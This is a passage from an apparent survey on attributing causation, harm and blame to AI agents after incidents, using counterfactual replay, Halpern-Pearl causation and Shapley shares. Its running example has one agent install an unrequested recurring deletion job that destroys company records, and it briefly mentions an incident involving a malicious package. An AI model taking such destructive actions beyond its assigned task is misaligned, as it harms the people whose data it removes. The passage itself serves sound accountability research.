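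With six cards, a team makes 12 bids. In at least half of those games, the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more ineligible bids in a cause, and the but-for definition included three or more. Most of the games had at least 13 actual causes under the modified definition, and typically four or more of these violated minimality. Correcting for such violations changed the players' degrees of responsibility, a numerical measure based on these causes, by up to 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method. The researchers knew the simple rules the players followed and every random draw. An investigator seldom knows a language model's policy this well and would have to estimate it by re-running the agent.

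Another approach uses the sequence of actions instead of equations, which preserves the order of events. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, build on a definition of the *primary cause* as the action that made the effect true, provided nothing later undid the effect. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible, or enabled it to produce the effect, are indirect causes. On the server, the primary cause would be Thursday's run of the job, and B's move and A's installation would be indirect causes. To check a primary cause, Khan and colleagues remove it from the sequence, along with any back-up actions it preempted. The effect should then no longer follow.

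They also cover quantities that change with time alone. In their example, a reactor core heats up by 35 degrees per second after a pipe ruptures, by 55 if the cooling fails, and by 100 if both happen. This approach suits harms that arrive without any final action, such as a log that slowly fills a disk. But only actions in the sequence can be causes, so C's missing check cannot count as one.

### Causing a loss and harming someone

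For three nights, A's job caused files to disappear but harmed nobody. To call an effect a harm, an investigator needs a measure of how well off someone is and a baseline to compare it with. Let the company's utility be 1 if the records are safe and the disk has space, 0.7 if the records are safe but the disk is full, 0.2 if the records are gone, and 0 if the whole server fails.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, compare the outcome with a *default utility*, roughly the level the affected party was entitled to expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below this default and taking the action instead of some alternative caused this outcome instead of a better one. They use the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation. With a default of 0.7, A's job harmed the company, including in the preemption version.

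The default depends on more than causal facts. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. This plausibly harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip, although the causal structure is the same. If the company had warned everyone that files in the shared folder might vanish at any time, one could argue for a default of 0.2, and then the loss would not count as a harm.

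They also define *strict harm*, which adds the requirement that the alternative, left to run its course, would not have turned out worse. Suppose a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car and injures its driver. Compared with doing nothing, steering into the fence harms the driver, but not strictly, because hitting the car would have been worse. The driver may reply that the car should have sounded an alert, which would have let the driver escape uninjured. Adding that option to the model makes the harm strict, so the manufacturer and the driver disagree about which options the model should contain.

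Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare the action with a *default action* instead. Given what actually happened, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

The maximum prevents benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others. Suppose half of all untreated patients die of a disease. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% recover in total. A second treatment cures 80% and kills 20%. Recovery rates alone can't distinguish the two treatments, but the first harms nobody compared with no treatment. Half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

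For agent A in the original example, the verdict depends on the default action:

| Default action for A | Outcome under the default | Utility | Harm done by A's job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up once on Monday | Records safe, disk has space | 1 | 0.8 |
| Leave the disk alone | Records safe, disk full | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Leave the disk alone, if the server would then have failed | Everything lost | 0 | 0 |
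| Install the nightly job | Records lost | 0.2 | 0 |

Beckers and colleagues object that, on Richens and colleagues' account, nobody who takes the default action can do harm. They argue that a patient is harmed when a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that sets off a rare allergic reaction, even though the prescription was the default. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a baseline, not a standard of good conduct, and that any action is trivially harmless compared with itself. Finding out what the drug did requires comparing it with no drug. Likewise, a company whose policy was to install nightly jobs would learn nothing about A's job from the last row of the table.

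A default action can also distinguish between omissions with the same causal structure. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a doctor who fails to treat a patient causes harm, because doctors treat patients by default, while a passing stranger who does the same only fails to help. If C's default is to check new jobs, C's omission did harm of 0.5, since removing the job would have left the records safe and the disk full. If B's default was to move old records into the shared folder, as agents there always did, B did no harm. With a default utility, the company's outcome is below the default whichever agent is assessed, so in the original example A, B and C all count as having harmed it. Choosing a default action therefore requires a view of what each party should have done, which the developer of an AI agent can at least write down in advance.

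Preemption makes the default action harder to use. In the two-job version, D's job would have deleted the records at midnight if A had left the disk alone, so the formula gives A a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues solve this with *path-specific harm*, which leaves out selected routes by which an action has its effect. Leaving out the route by which A's job kept D's job from deleting the records makes the harm positive again. Beckers and colleagues object that the modeller can tailor the result by choosing the routes.

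The reply uses two cases with identical equations. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which prevents another thief from stealing $2. In the other, someone shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death. Many people would say the thief harmed Bob and the shooter didn't, so no formula based only on the equations can match both judgments. This is a good argument for stating which routes count, but it gives the investigator no rule for choosing them.

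The definition with a default utility also has difficulties. Richens and colleagues imagine a drowning soldier whose officer could attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank and the soldier dies. The soldier would have died either way, but the definition still counts the officer's decision as a harm. It holds fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, and under that condition a rescue attempt would have saved the soldier.

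On the server, C would be in the officer's position if A had been ready to reinstall the job as soon as C removed it. The multi-agent definition of Triantafyllou and colleagues doesn't help here, because it treats A's reinstallation as a contingency and still counts C's omission as a cause.

Later repairs are also a problem for that definition. If another agent restores the records from a backup on Friday, the company is back at its default utility, so the deletion counts as harmless. Richens and colleagues give the example of a theft that a colleague reimburses in full. Under path-specific harm, the theft still counts as harmful.

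### Choosing a model and searching it

A modeler's choice of variables can change which actions count as causes, even when the facts stay the same. In the version where both jobs run at once, the modeler can add three variables that record whether only A's job ran, only D's job ran, or both ran. If the modeler holds the first two at 0 and removes A's job, the equations give no loss, so A is a cause in its own right, and so is D. If the modeler adds only the variable for "D's job ran alone", A is a cause, but D is neither a cause nor part of one.

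Halpern regards this as a strength, because the model should include a variable for how the loss came about only if people care about that. But in a dispute between the suppliers of A and D, D's supplier would have a strong reason to propose the model with one extra variable. Beckers and colleagues answer that people need a causal model to conduct such a dispute properly, even though the model isn't meant to settle it by itself. Admitting only variables that correspond to events in the record would also help.

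Chance also makes causation harder to test, because several models can give the same probabilities for everything the agents do and still predict different outcomes for a particular run if an earlier action had been different. Triantafyllou and colleagues chose a class of models that excludes one kind of counterintuitive answer, and they acknowledge that such a choice can strongly affect causal claims.

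Judgments of normality are open to a similar objection. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations" and added a theory of defaults. Without defaults, too many omissions count as causes. For example, an accountant with access to the server could also have removed A's job, and a model with a variable for the accountant makes that omission a but-for cause too. A world in which C does the assigned check is at least as normal as what happened, while a world in which an accountant inspects scheduled jobs is less normal. The theory therefore gives the sensible answer that C's omission is a cause and the accountant's is not. But this answer relies on custom and duty, and AI agents have few settled customs. People may well disagree about whether an agent asked to free disk space would normally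 install a permanent job. A company can reduce such disagreement by writing down its expectations before anything goes wrong.

Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation. Halpern proved that deciding whether a variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete under the modified definition, so no known method is fast on every large model. Deciding whether harm occurred is at least as hard as deciding causation. Beckers and colleagues expect real cases to need only a few variables with a few values each. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes, which nobody can enumerate.

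*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) introduced TrAC, the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause under the modified definition and only actual causes. An earlier exact method returned only one smallest cause, which in the deleted-records example could have been B's move alone. TrAC starts from the outcome that didn't happen, here the survival of the records, and works backward through the equations to find all combinations of values compatible with it. It then tests sets of earlier variables against those combinations.

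In the worst case, the number of tests grows as 3 to the power of the number of earlier variables, because each variable can be changed, frozen or left alone. The preemption version has six (A, B, C, D, P and Q), which gives at most about 3⁶ = 729 tests. In experiments on random models with yes-or-no variables, TrAC was practical for up to 15 variables. If each of the 37 events that AgentSight kept in its password-file test were a variable, the bound would be about 4.5 × 10¹⁷, although discarding unworkable candidates early can greatly reduce the work. An investigator with a long agent run would still have to choose a few events to model before starting the search. TrAC also needs the equations as input, so somebody must already know where B would have put the records if A had never cleared the folder.

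## Measuring an action's effect by replaying the run

An investigator who doesn't know how agent B would have reacted if Monday had gone differently can try to find out with *counterfactual replay*, which means re-running a recorded trajectory with one action changed to see whether the outcome changes. The procedure has four steps.

1. Restore the environment and the agents to their state just before the action.
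2. Replace the action, either with one that the investigator chooses or with a fresh draw from the same agent.
3. Let the run continue from there.
4. Compare the outcome with the original one.

In the deleted-records example, the investigator would restore a copy of the server to Monday morning, have A do a single clean-up instead of installing the job, and let the copy run until Friday. If the records survive, A's job was a but-for cause. (Testing for an actual cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition may also mean forcing other variables to keep the values they had.)

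One replay proves little, because a language model picks its words partly at random. B might put the records somewhere else the second time for reasons unrelated to A. Investigators therefore repeat each replay and compare how often the harm occurs. They also need to know how often it would occur if they restarted the run and changed nothing. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measure this with a placebo. They replay the agent's original action from the same point and subtract the result from that of the changed replay. They tested this on 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online shop. When they restarted these runs at a random step and kept the original action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, an investigator would attribute these recoveries to whatever they had changed.

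### Replaying failed runs with CausalFlow

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) automates the procedure for single agents. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes three slightly edited versions. The system substitutes each version into the run, recomputes the later steps and checks the final answer. The step's *causal responsibility score* is 1 if any version turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. If several versions succeed, the system keeps the one with the smallest edit.

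| Type of task | Failed runs | Runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| Python programming | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Web research questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical browsing | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |
| All | 1,299 | 555 (42.7%) |

Many of these repairs weren't tested by replaying the run. The system re-executes the later steps only where a program can do so, as with the Python tasks. For the web and medical tasks, a language model predicts whether the changed run would have succeeded. The paper's main text says the same of the mathematics problems, but its appendix says that the system re-executed them, so the number of repairs based on a prediction is somewhere between 181 and 354 of the 555. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing benchmarks by hand and confirmed about 91% of the web repairs and 86% of the medical ones.

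The model that wrote the edits could see the correct answer but was told not to use it directly. When it couldn't see the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on the web questions and by 6 on the medical ones. A model that knows the answer could put it into almost any step, which would make a harmless step look responsible for the failure.

As Canale and Soulis point out, CausalFlow also reports no placebo. If a restarted run had a 27.7% chance of recovering by itself, as in their simulation, a step with no influence would still look responsible whenever at least one of its three restarts recovered, which would happen in about 62% of cases (1 − 0.723³). The true figure for CausalFlow may be far lower, especially where the later steps are ordinary code, but nobody has measured it. The 42.7% is better read as the share of failures that a small edit could fix than as the share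 for which the system found the cause.

### Fresh or original randomness

When a replayed run continues, its later steps can either draw new random numbers or reuse the ones from the original run. Mahale uses an invented chain of four steps to show that this choice can determine which step looks responsible.

The chain consists of an idle step, a retrieval, another idle step and a tool call. Each of the first three is a fair coin toss that gives 0 or 1, and the idle steps have no influence on anything. The tool call copies the retrieval's value with 90% probability and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is

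Y = 0.5 × retrieval + 0.5 × tool call.

In the run under investigation, the retrieval and the tool call both gave 1, so the outcome Y was 1. To measure a step's *total effect*, the investigator holds everything before the step fixed, resamples the step's value many times, and subtracts the original outcome, 1, from the average outcome.

With fresh randomness, redrawing the first idle step also redraws the retrieval and the tool call that follow it. The average outcome drops to 0.5, so the idle step's effect is −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same effect. Redrawing the second idle step leaves the retrieval at 1 but redraws the tool call. The average is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the effect is −0.05, the same as for the tool call. Mahale proves that these ties occur in every run of the chain, so more re-runs can't break them.

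When the replay reuses the original randomness, the tool call gets the same random number as before and copies the retrieval again. The retrieval still scores −0.50, but both idle steps now score exactly zero.

| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect | Fresh randomness minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
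| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.45 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

A step's *direct effect* is what remains when the investigator forces every later step to repeat its original action. Its *mediated effect* is the rest of the total effect under the original randomness, and comes from later steps acting differently. If the tool call stays at 1 while the retrieval changes, the average outcome is 0.75, so half of the retrieval's effect is direct. This split relies on an artificial situation, because the tool call would give 1 only one time in ten when the retrieval gives 0. The two parts can also have opposite signs. In Mahale's example, a retrieval supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a variant of the chain with opposing paths, the mediated part is four thirds of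 the total, so reporting it as a percentage makes no sense.

The last column applies Canale and Soulis's placebo to Mahale's chain. Restarting with the first idle step's original value also gives an average of 0.5, so the difference is zero. For the retrieval, the placebo gives 0.95, so the difference is 0.5 − 0.95 = −0.45. The placebo therefore breaks the ties without a record of the original random numbers, which few companies keep. But it measures what usually happens from that point on. Finding what would have happened in this particular run requires the original random numbers.

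An idle step always scores zero when the replay keeps the original randomness, but a decisive step can also score exactly zero, so a zero doesn't prove that a step was idle. In about one run in ten, the tool call reverses the retrieval. The retrieval gives 1, the tool call gives 0, and Y is 0.5. If the investigator changes the retrieval to 0 and keeps the tool call's random number, the tool call reverses it again and gives 1, so Y is still 0.5. The retrieval's direct effect in such a run is −0.25, but its effect through the tool call cancels this out. The cancellation is exact only because both paths have equal weight; at five other weights, Mahale found no exact zeros.

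Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, noticed that early idle steps look influential under fresh randomness. To correct for this, he uses a *point-of-commitment rule*, which picks the latest step whose effect is still statistically distinguishable from zero. After that step, choosing a new action no longer rescues the run. Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the chain, and it picked the tool call every time. Picking the step with the largest effect under the original randomness instead gave the retrieval in 52 of the 60. Mahale regards both answers as defensible. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, while the largest-effect rule finds the step whose own action made the difference. Anyone reporting an attribution therefore has to say which of the two it identifies.

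For delayed harms, the point-of-commitment rule inherently favors the trigger. Suppose that in a re-run A would install a nightly job 60% of the time and otherwise do a single clean-up, and that B would choose the shared folder 50% of the time whatever A did. C never checks. Redrawing B's action still saves the records in half of the re-runs, so the rule selects B, however reckless A's job was. If later steps keep their original randomness, A's total effect on the loss is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and B's is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. These figures mostly reflect how likely each agent was to act differently. If the investigator instead forces A to do a single clean-up, or forces B to use another folder, the effect is −1 in both cases.

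If an agent always acts the same way, redrawing its action changes nothing. For example, if B puts old files in the shared folder every time, B's measured effect is zero. Mahale describes such a zero as the absence of a measurement and advises reporting how often the redrawn action differed from the original. To test such an agent, the investigator has to choose a different action and force the agent to take it.

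Reusing the original randomness is also hard in practice. A language model chooses each token, a word or piece of a word, by drawing a random number and seeing which token it falls on. Once the preceding text has changed, the same number can fall on a different token. Mahale tested this on artificial token distributions, not on a language model, using pairs that differed by a moderate amount (a total variation distance of 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1). Shared random numbers picked the same token between 63% and 0.4% of the time, depending on the size of the vocabulary and the shape of the distributions. A better method, maximal coupling, picked the same token 82% of the time in every case, but it needs the full probabilities from both runs. Turning off random choice doesn't solve the problem either. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab that Mahale cites, 1,000 answers to one prompt at the least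 random setting included 80 different versions, because the server's changing workload affected the arithmetic.

### Effects through agents and effects through the environment

Mahale's direct and mediated effects treat all later steps alike. With several agents, it is more informative to separate what the other agents did differently from what the environment did by itself. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, derive a formula for this. Let a be the actual action and a′ the alternative. Let Y(x, z) be the expected outcome if the environment receives action x while all agents later act as they would have acted after z. The original outcome is Y(a, a), and

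- total effect = Y(a′, a′) − Y(a, a)
- effect through agents = Y(a, a′) − Y(a, a)
- reverse effect through the environment = Y(a, a′) − Y(a′, a′)

so that

total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect through the environment.

To find the effect through agents, the investigator keeps the original action but has every agent behave afterwards as if the action had been different. The reverse effect is found by starting from the altered run and having only the environment respond as if the original action had been taken. Subtracting this reverse effect from the effect through agents adds the environment's contribution.

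The paper's main example is a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which an AI system recommends treatments and a clinician can override them. In one simulated case, the clinician followed the recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had chosen a different treatment at that step, it would have had about an 82% chance of success. Of this total effect, 45.6% came from what the clinician and the AI would have done differently in later steps, and the other 54.4% came from the change in the patient's condition. Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the agents' part between the clinician and the AI with Shapley shares, a method from game theory. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later responses should bear only 73.5% of the blame.

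For agent A, the split would show whether the job did its damage by itself or by changing what B did. Let Y be 1 if the company loses the records, a be the nightly job and a′ be a single clean-up. In the basic version of the example, B behaves the same way after either action, moving the records to the shared folder, so the effect through agents is 1 − 1 = 0 and the whole effect of −1 passes through the environment.

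Now suppose B chose the shared folder only because the job kept space free there. With only a single clean-up, the folder would have filled up again by Thursday and B would have gone elsewhere. If the job runs but B goes elsewhere, the records survive, so the effect through agents is 0 − 1 = −1 and the effect through the environment is 0.

This second result depends on the order in which the formula takes the two parts. If the investigator removes the job first and keeps B's move as it was, the records also survive, and the environment's part is −1. Because either change alone prevents the loss, adding their separate effects would give −2, although the total effect is −1. The formula avoids this double counting by assigning the overlap to the agents, but an equally valid formula with the roles reversed would assign it to the environment. In a case like this, it is more honest to report that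 either change would have prevented the loss than to attribute 100% to the agents and 0% to the environment.

The sepsis figures come from a simulator in which the researchers could sample the hidden chance events consistent with the original run. They also had to assume a particular form for how chance affects the patient and the agents. On a real server used by agents from several suppliers, an investigator would have to estimate Y(a, a′) without a model of how those agents react.

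### What an investigator has to restore

How much of the original situation a replay must restore is partly a mathematical question. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how reinforcement learning assigns credit in language models, proves one result about when replay works and another about when text logs fail.

Zhang defines an action's credit as the expected difference in reward between taking it and taking a stated alternative from the same prior state. An investigator can estimate this by restoring that full state before each of the two actions, including anything hidden that affects what follows. The average difference in reward between the two branches is an unbiased estimate of the credit if both actions are possible in that state and both branches use the same later behaviour, stopping time, scoring rule and treatment of chance. Repeating the comparison makes the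 estimate more precise.

Zhang adds that sharing random numbers between the branches changes only the precision of the estimate. This is compatible with Mahale because the two make different comparisons. Zhang runs both branches forward and averages over chance, as the placebo method does. Mahale compares the re-runs with one outcome that has already happened, and in that case reusing the old random numbers changes the quantity being estimated.

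The negative result concerns investigators who have only a text log of the history, the action and the outcome. Zhang's proof is a small construction, which a version of the server example can illustrate. The disk is nearly full on half of all Mondays, and the log doesn't record this. A sees it and installs a job on exactly those Mondays. Nothing ever goes wrong. Two quite different worlds would produce this log:

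| | Without the job on a nearly full disk | With the job on a half-empty disk | Average effect of the job on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | The server would have failed | Nothing would have gone wrong | +1/2 |
| World 2 | Nothing would have gone wrong | The job would have deleted needed files | −1/2 |

The job helps on average in world 1 and does harm on average in world 2. The logs are identical, so no method can tell the two worlds apart from the text alone, not even a statistical estimator or a language model reading a million transcripts. An investigator can resolve this by restoring the hidden state, or by justifying the assumption that, given the recorded state, the agent's choice gives no further information about how things would have turned out and each action had some chance of occurring. Recording the disk's free space wouldn't be enough here, because A always acts the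 same way at a given level of free space.

Zhang ranks evidence in four tiers, from strongest to weakest: replay from a restored state, causal inference from logs under stated assumptions, replay inside a model of the environment, and prediction alone. By that standard, CausalFlow's Python repairs come closest to the top tier because it re-executes them, while its web repairs belong in the bottom two because it only predicts their outcomes.

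### Replay in a persistent environment

Restoring the full state is feasible in a closed test environment. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated computer for an agent, that saves and restores its files and memory in milliseconds. A shared company server is harder to restore, partly because investigators can't easily tell whether they have restored everything.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested whether restored runs match the original. They used 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, with a fixed program in place of a language model. When they restored several copies of a snapshot and gave each the original run's random seed, the copies always matched one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time,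 and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshot had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault, and neither would comparing final grades, which were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also reviewed the main replay methods for agents, including those of Shah and of Bonagiri and colleagues, and found no report of how closely any method's restored runs match the original.

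Hidden differences between a replay and the original run can stay harmless until a later action exposes them. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the gap came from differences in printed text about when login tokens expire. For one run, the reconstructions with and without these resets passed every check and had identical database contents, but one had reused a single login token where the other had created 20. Liu and Lu then ran a program that logged out and tried to write something with the first token. The write failed in one reconstruction and succeeded in the other.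 *Lost in Recovery* (2026) warns of the same problem on computers that agents operate through the screen, where a configuration file can change without altering the screenshot. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) notes that taking more samples can't generally remove a systematic shift caused by imperfect restoration.

Tools with real effects are another obstacle. Repeating the PyPI incident on the real registry would publish the malicious package again. Shah excludes such tools and uses imitations instead. Recorded tool responses work only if the agent makes the same requests, so *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) calls for an explicit rule for requests that match no recording. Mahale's specification would have each tool declare whether its effects are reversible. A replay would then block calls to the unsafe tools and record each blocked call, since skipping a call also changes what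 the replay measures.

Restoring the live server would usually be a mistake. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, showed in small experiments that restoring a file from an earlier snapshot wipes out whatever others have written since. Returning the company's server to Monday morning would erase four days of everyone's work. It also wouldn't undo effects outside the server, such as an outsider having read a leaked file. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that, with every recovery system it compares, effects already released to outside services must still be handled separately. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, found some way of rolling back a bad record or its consequences in only 27 of 435 works.

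Replaying the run on a copy of the server avoids repeating the damage, but investigators still have to reproduce what the other agents did. By the time anyone investigates, B's supplier may have replaced its model, and nobody can re-run the employees who used the server that week. Each extra step can also make the copy diverge from the original for unrelated reasons. If each of 300 later commands had a 1% chance of causing this, only about 5% of re-runs would reach Thursday night without diverging.

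Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that if investigators edit only the transcript an agent sees and leave the server as it is, they measure the effect of what the agent is shown in the current environment. If the earlier action also changed the environment, the replay has to start before that action or change the environment as well. They cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in one codebase. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each fix from a correct codebase, but only 36.5% when they inherited whatever the earlier fixes had left behind. This comparison was possible because the benchmark's designers had a correct codebase to swap in.

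The company in the example can still run a smaller experiment by setting up two copies of the shared folder, one with A's job and one without, and repeating B's recorded move in both. Dummy files with the same modification dates can replace the lost records. No language model has to run again, because the job is an ordinary script whose behaviour depends only on the files and the clock. The experiment would show that the job deletes what B moved, and that the records survive without it. It can't show whether B would have chosen that folder if A had never cleared it. To test that, the company would have to run B, or the nearest model still available, many times on both versions of the server and count where the files end up.

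## Dividing responsibility among several agents

Causal tests and replays can establish that A, B and C all contributed to the loss of the records, but an insurer splitting the cost, or a developer deciding how heavily to penalise A in training, also needs a number for each agent. The two most common ways of computing that number give different answers.

### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

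*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) defines a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. In the paper's election example, if a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six supporters could have changed the result, so each has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others have to switch before a single vote matters, so each supporter has degree 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has degree 0.

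In the deleted-records example, A, B and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because changing what any one of them did would have saved the records. If agent D had installed an identical job that ran at the same moment as A's, removing A's job would save the records only if D's were removed too. A and D would then each have degree 1/2, and B and C would still have degree 1.

If D's job runs two hours later, D has degree 0 because its job deleted nothing. A has degree 1 if the investigator holds that fact fixed, as in the earlier causal test. But it is odd to imagine a working job that finds old records at midnight and leaves them alone. If the investigator rules that out, they have to suppose that D's job was cancelled, and A's degree drops to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern allow either choice.

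These numbers are not shares, and in the original example they add up to 3. They also ignore the size of each contribution, which matters for harms that build up gradually. Chockler and Halpern suggest adding weights. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch, another dumps 100, and either load would have broken it, the weighted degrees are 0.9 and 0.1. (Their own porch holds 999 pounds. In that case each load is a but-for cause, so by their formula both people have degree 1 whatever the weights.)

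An agent can be fully responsible in this sense but only slightly to blame. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. An agent's *degree of blame* is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If each marksman thinks the bullet is equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

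Suppose that on Monday A gives a 90% chance that its job will never delete anything important, an 8% chance that it will do so as the only such job, and a 2% chance that a second job will delete the same files at the same moment. A's degree of blame is

0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.09.

On Friday everyone knows there was a loss, which rules out the first possibility. The same calculation then gives 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.9. Chockler and Halpern point out that legal theories differ on whether to use the beliefs a person had before acting, the beliefs after the event, or the beliefs the person ought to have had. With a delayed harm, this choice can change the result tenfold.

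Investigators rarely know what a language model believed, and Anthropic got unreliable answers when it questioned its model about the PyPI incident. Investigators can more easily establish what A should have expected, for example from a log showing how often people had moved old files into that folder.

### Shapley shares

A voter on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1 in both a 1–0 vote and a 100–99 vote, although the voter in the second might reasonably feel less responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggested that this difference could be captured by the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members.

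To apply it to the server, start from a world in which everyone does the alternative: A installs no job, B uses another folder and C checks new jobs. Then switch the agents to their actual behaviour one at a time, and charge each one with any change in the outcome at the moment it switches. The result depends on the order, so repeat this for every possible order and take the average. As a formula, agent j's share is

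φ(j) = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of agents, S runs over all groups that don't include j, and v(S) is the outcome when only the members of S behave as they really did.

A, B and C can switch in six orders. The loss appears only when the last of the three switches, and each agent is last in two orders, so each has a share of 1/3. Adding D, which duplicates A's job, makes 24 orders. A brings about the loss only if B and C have already switched and D hasn't, which happens in two orders (B, C, A, D and C, B, A, D). A's share is therefore 2/24 = 1/12, and so is D's. B and C divide the other 20 orders equally, so each has a share of 10/24 = 5/12.

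| | One job: degree | One job: Shapley | Both jobs at once: degree | Both jobs at once: Shapley | D's job later: degree | D's job later: Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1 or 1/2 | 1/12 |
| B | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 | 1 | 5/12 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 5/12 | 1 | 5/12 |
| D | – | – | 1/2 | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 |

A weakness of the calculation is that it uses only the final outcome for each combination of behaviours. In the last column, D therefore gets the same share as A, even though D's job ran two hours too late to delete anything.

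Investigators can estimate v(S) by replay. Shah does this for the steps of a single agent's run, keeping the steps in S as they were, resampling the rest, and measuring how often the run still goes wrong. Because the number of possible sets S doubles with each added step, he samples random orderings of the steps and pairs each with its reverse. He avoids the common shortcut of truncating an ordering, since it can skip a decisive late step.

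In their work on sepsis treatment, Triantafyllou and colleagues use Shapley shares to divide only the effect through agents, described in the previous section. They compute a group's *agent-specific effect* in the same way as the effect through agents, except that only the group's members react to the alternative while everyone else repeats what they did.

In the basic server example, no other agent reacts to A's job, so there is nothing to divide. Suppose instead that B chose the folder for its free space, and that a backup agent, E, skipped the folder because it had a clean-up job. If B alone had behaved as though A had done a single clean-up, it would have put the records elsewhere and they would have survived. If E alone had behaved that way, it would have backed up the records. Each change alone has an effect of −1 on the loss, and so do both together. Adding the two separate effects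 would count the same avoided loss twice. The Shapley shares are −1/2 each.

This double counting can be large. Triantafyllou and colleagues examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have saved a simulated patient, and the sum of the clinician's and the AI system's separate effects differed from their combined effect by up to 95%. Shapley shares always add up to the combined effect, and they are the only shares that do so while giving nothing to an agent that contributes nothing, treating equal contributors equally, and rising with an agent's own contribution. In the sepsis case from the previous section, the AI's later responses accounted for 26.5% of the total effect (the part left out of the clinician's blame), and the clinician's later responses accounted for 19.1%.

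### Should a duplicate hazard lower anyone's share?

D's duplicate job cuts A's degree of responsibility from 1 to 1/2 and its Shapley share from 1/3 to 1/12, although A's actions are the same in both cases. With n identical jobs, each installer has a degree of 1/n and a Shapley share of 2 / (n(n + 1)(n + 2)). For ten jobs, these are 1/10 and 1/660, so the ten installers together have a Shapley share of 1/66, and B and C split the remaining 65/66.

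Engineers can use this to decide what to fix. Removing one of ten jobs achieves nothing, so the effort is better spent on C's check. Chockler and Halpern recommend using the degree of responsibility to test whether a system tolerates faults, and concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

It is a perverse basis for penalties, though, because if ten copies of one model each install the job, the penalty per copy nearly vanishes just when the bad behavior is most widespread. The developer can avoid this by counting all copies of a model as a single player, which brings the model's share back to 1/3. Chockler and Halpern cite the principle in American tort law that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the full amount from any of the wrongdoers who can pay.

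The case for lowering A's share assumes that the total amount of responsibility is fixed. A repair bill is a fixed total, so Shapley shares are at least a suitable way to divide it, but how badly A behaved doesn't depend on whether D did the same. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, Bernstein doubts that causal theories can settle such questions, arguing that the leading ones can't capture the causal differences that matter to moral judgments of agents.

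### Lowering a score by trying more often

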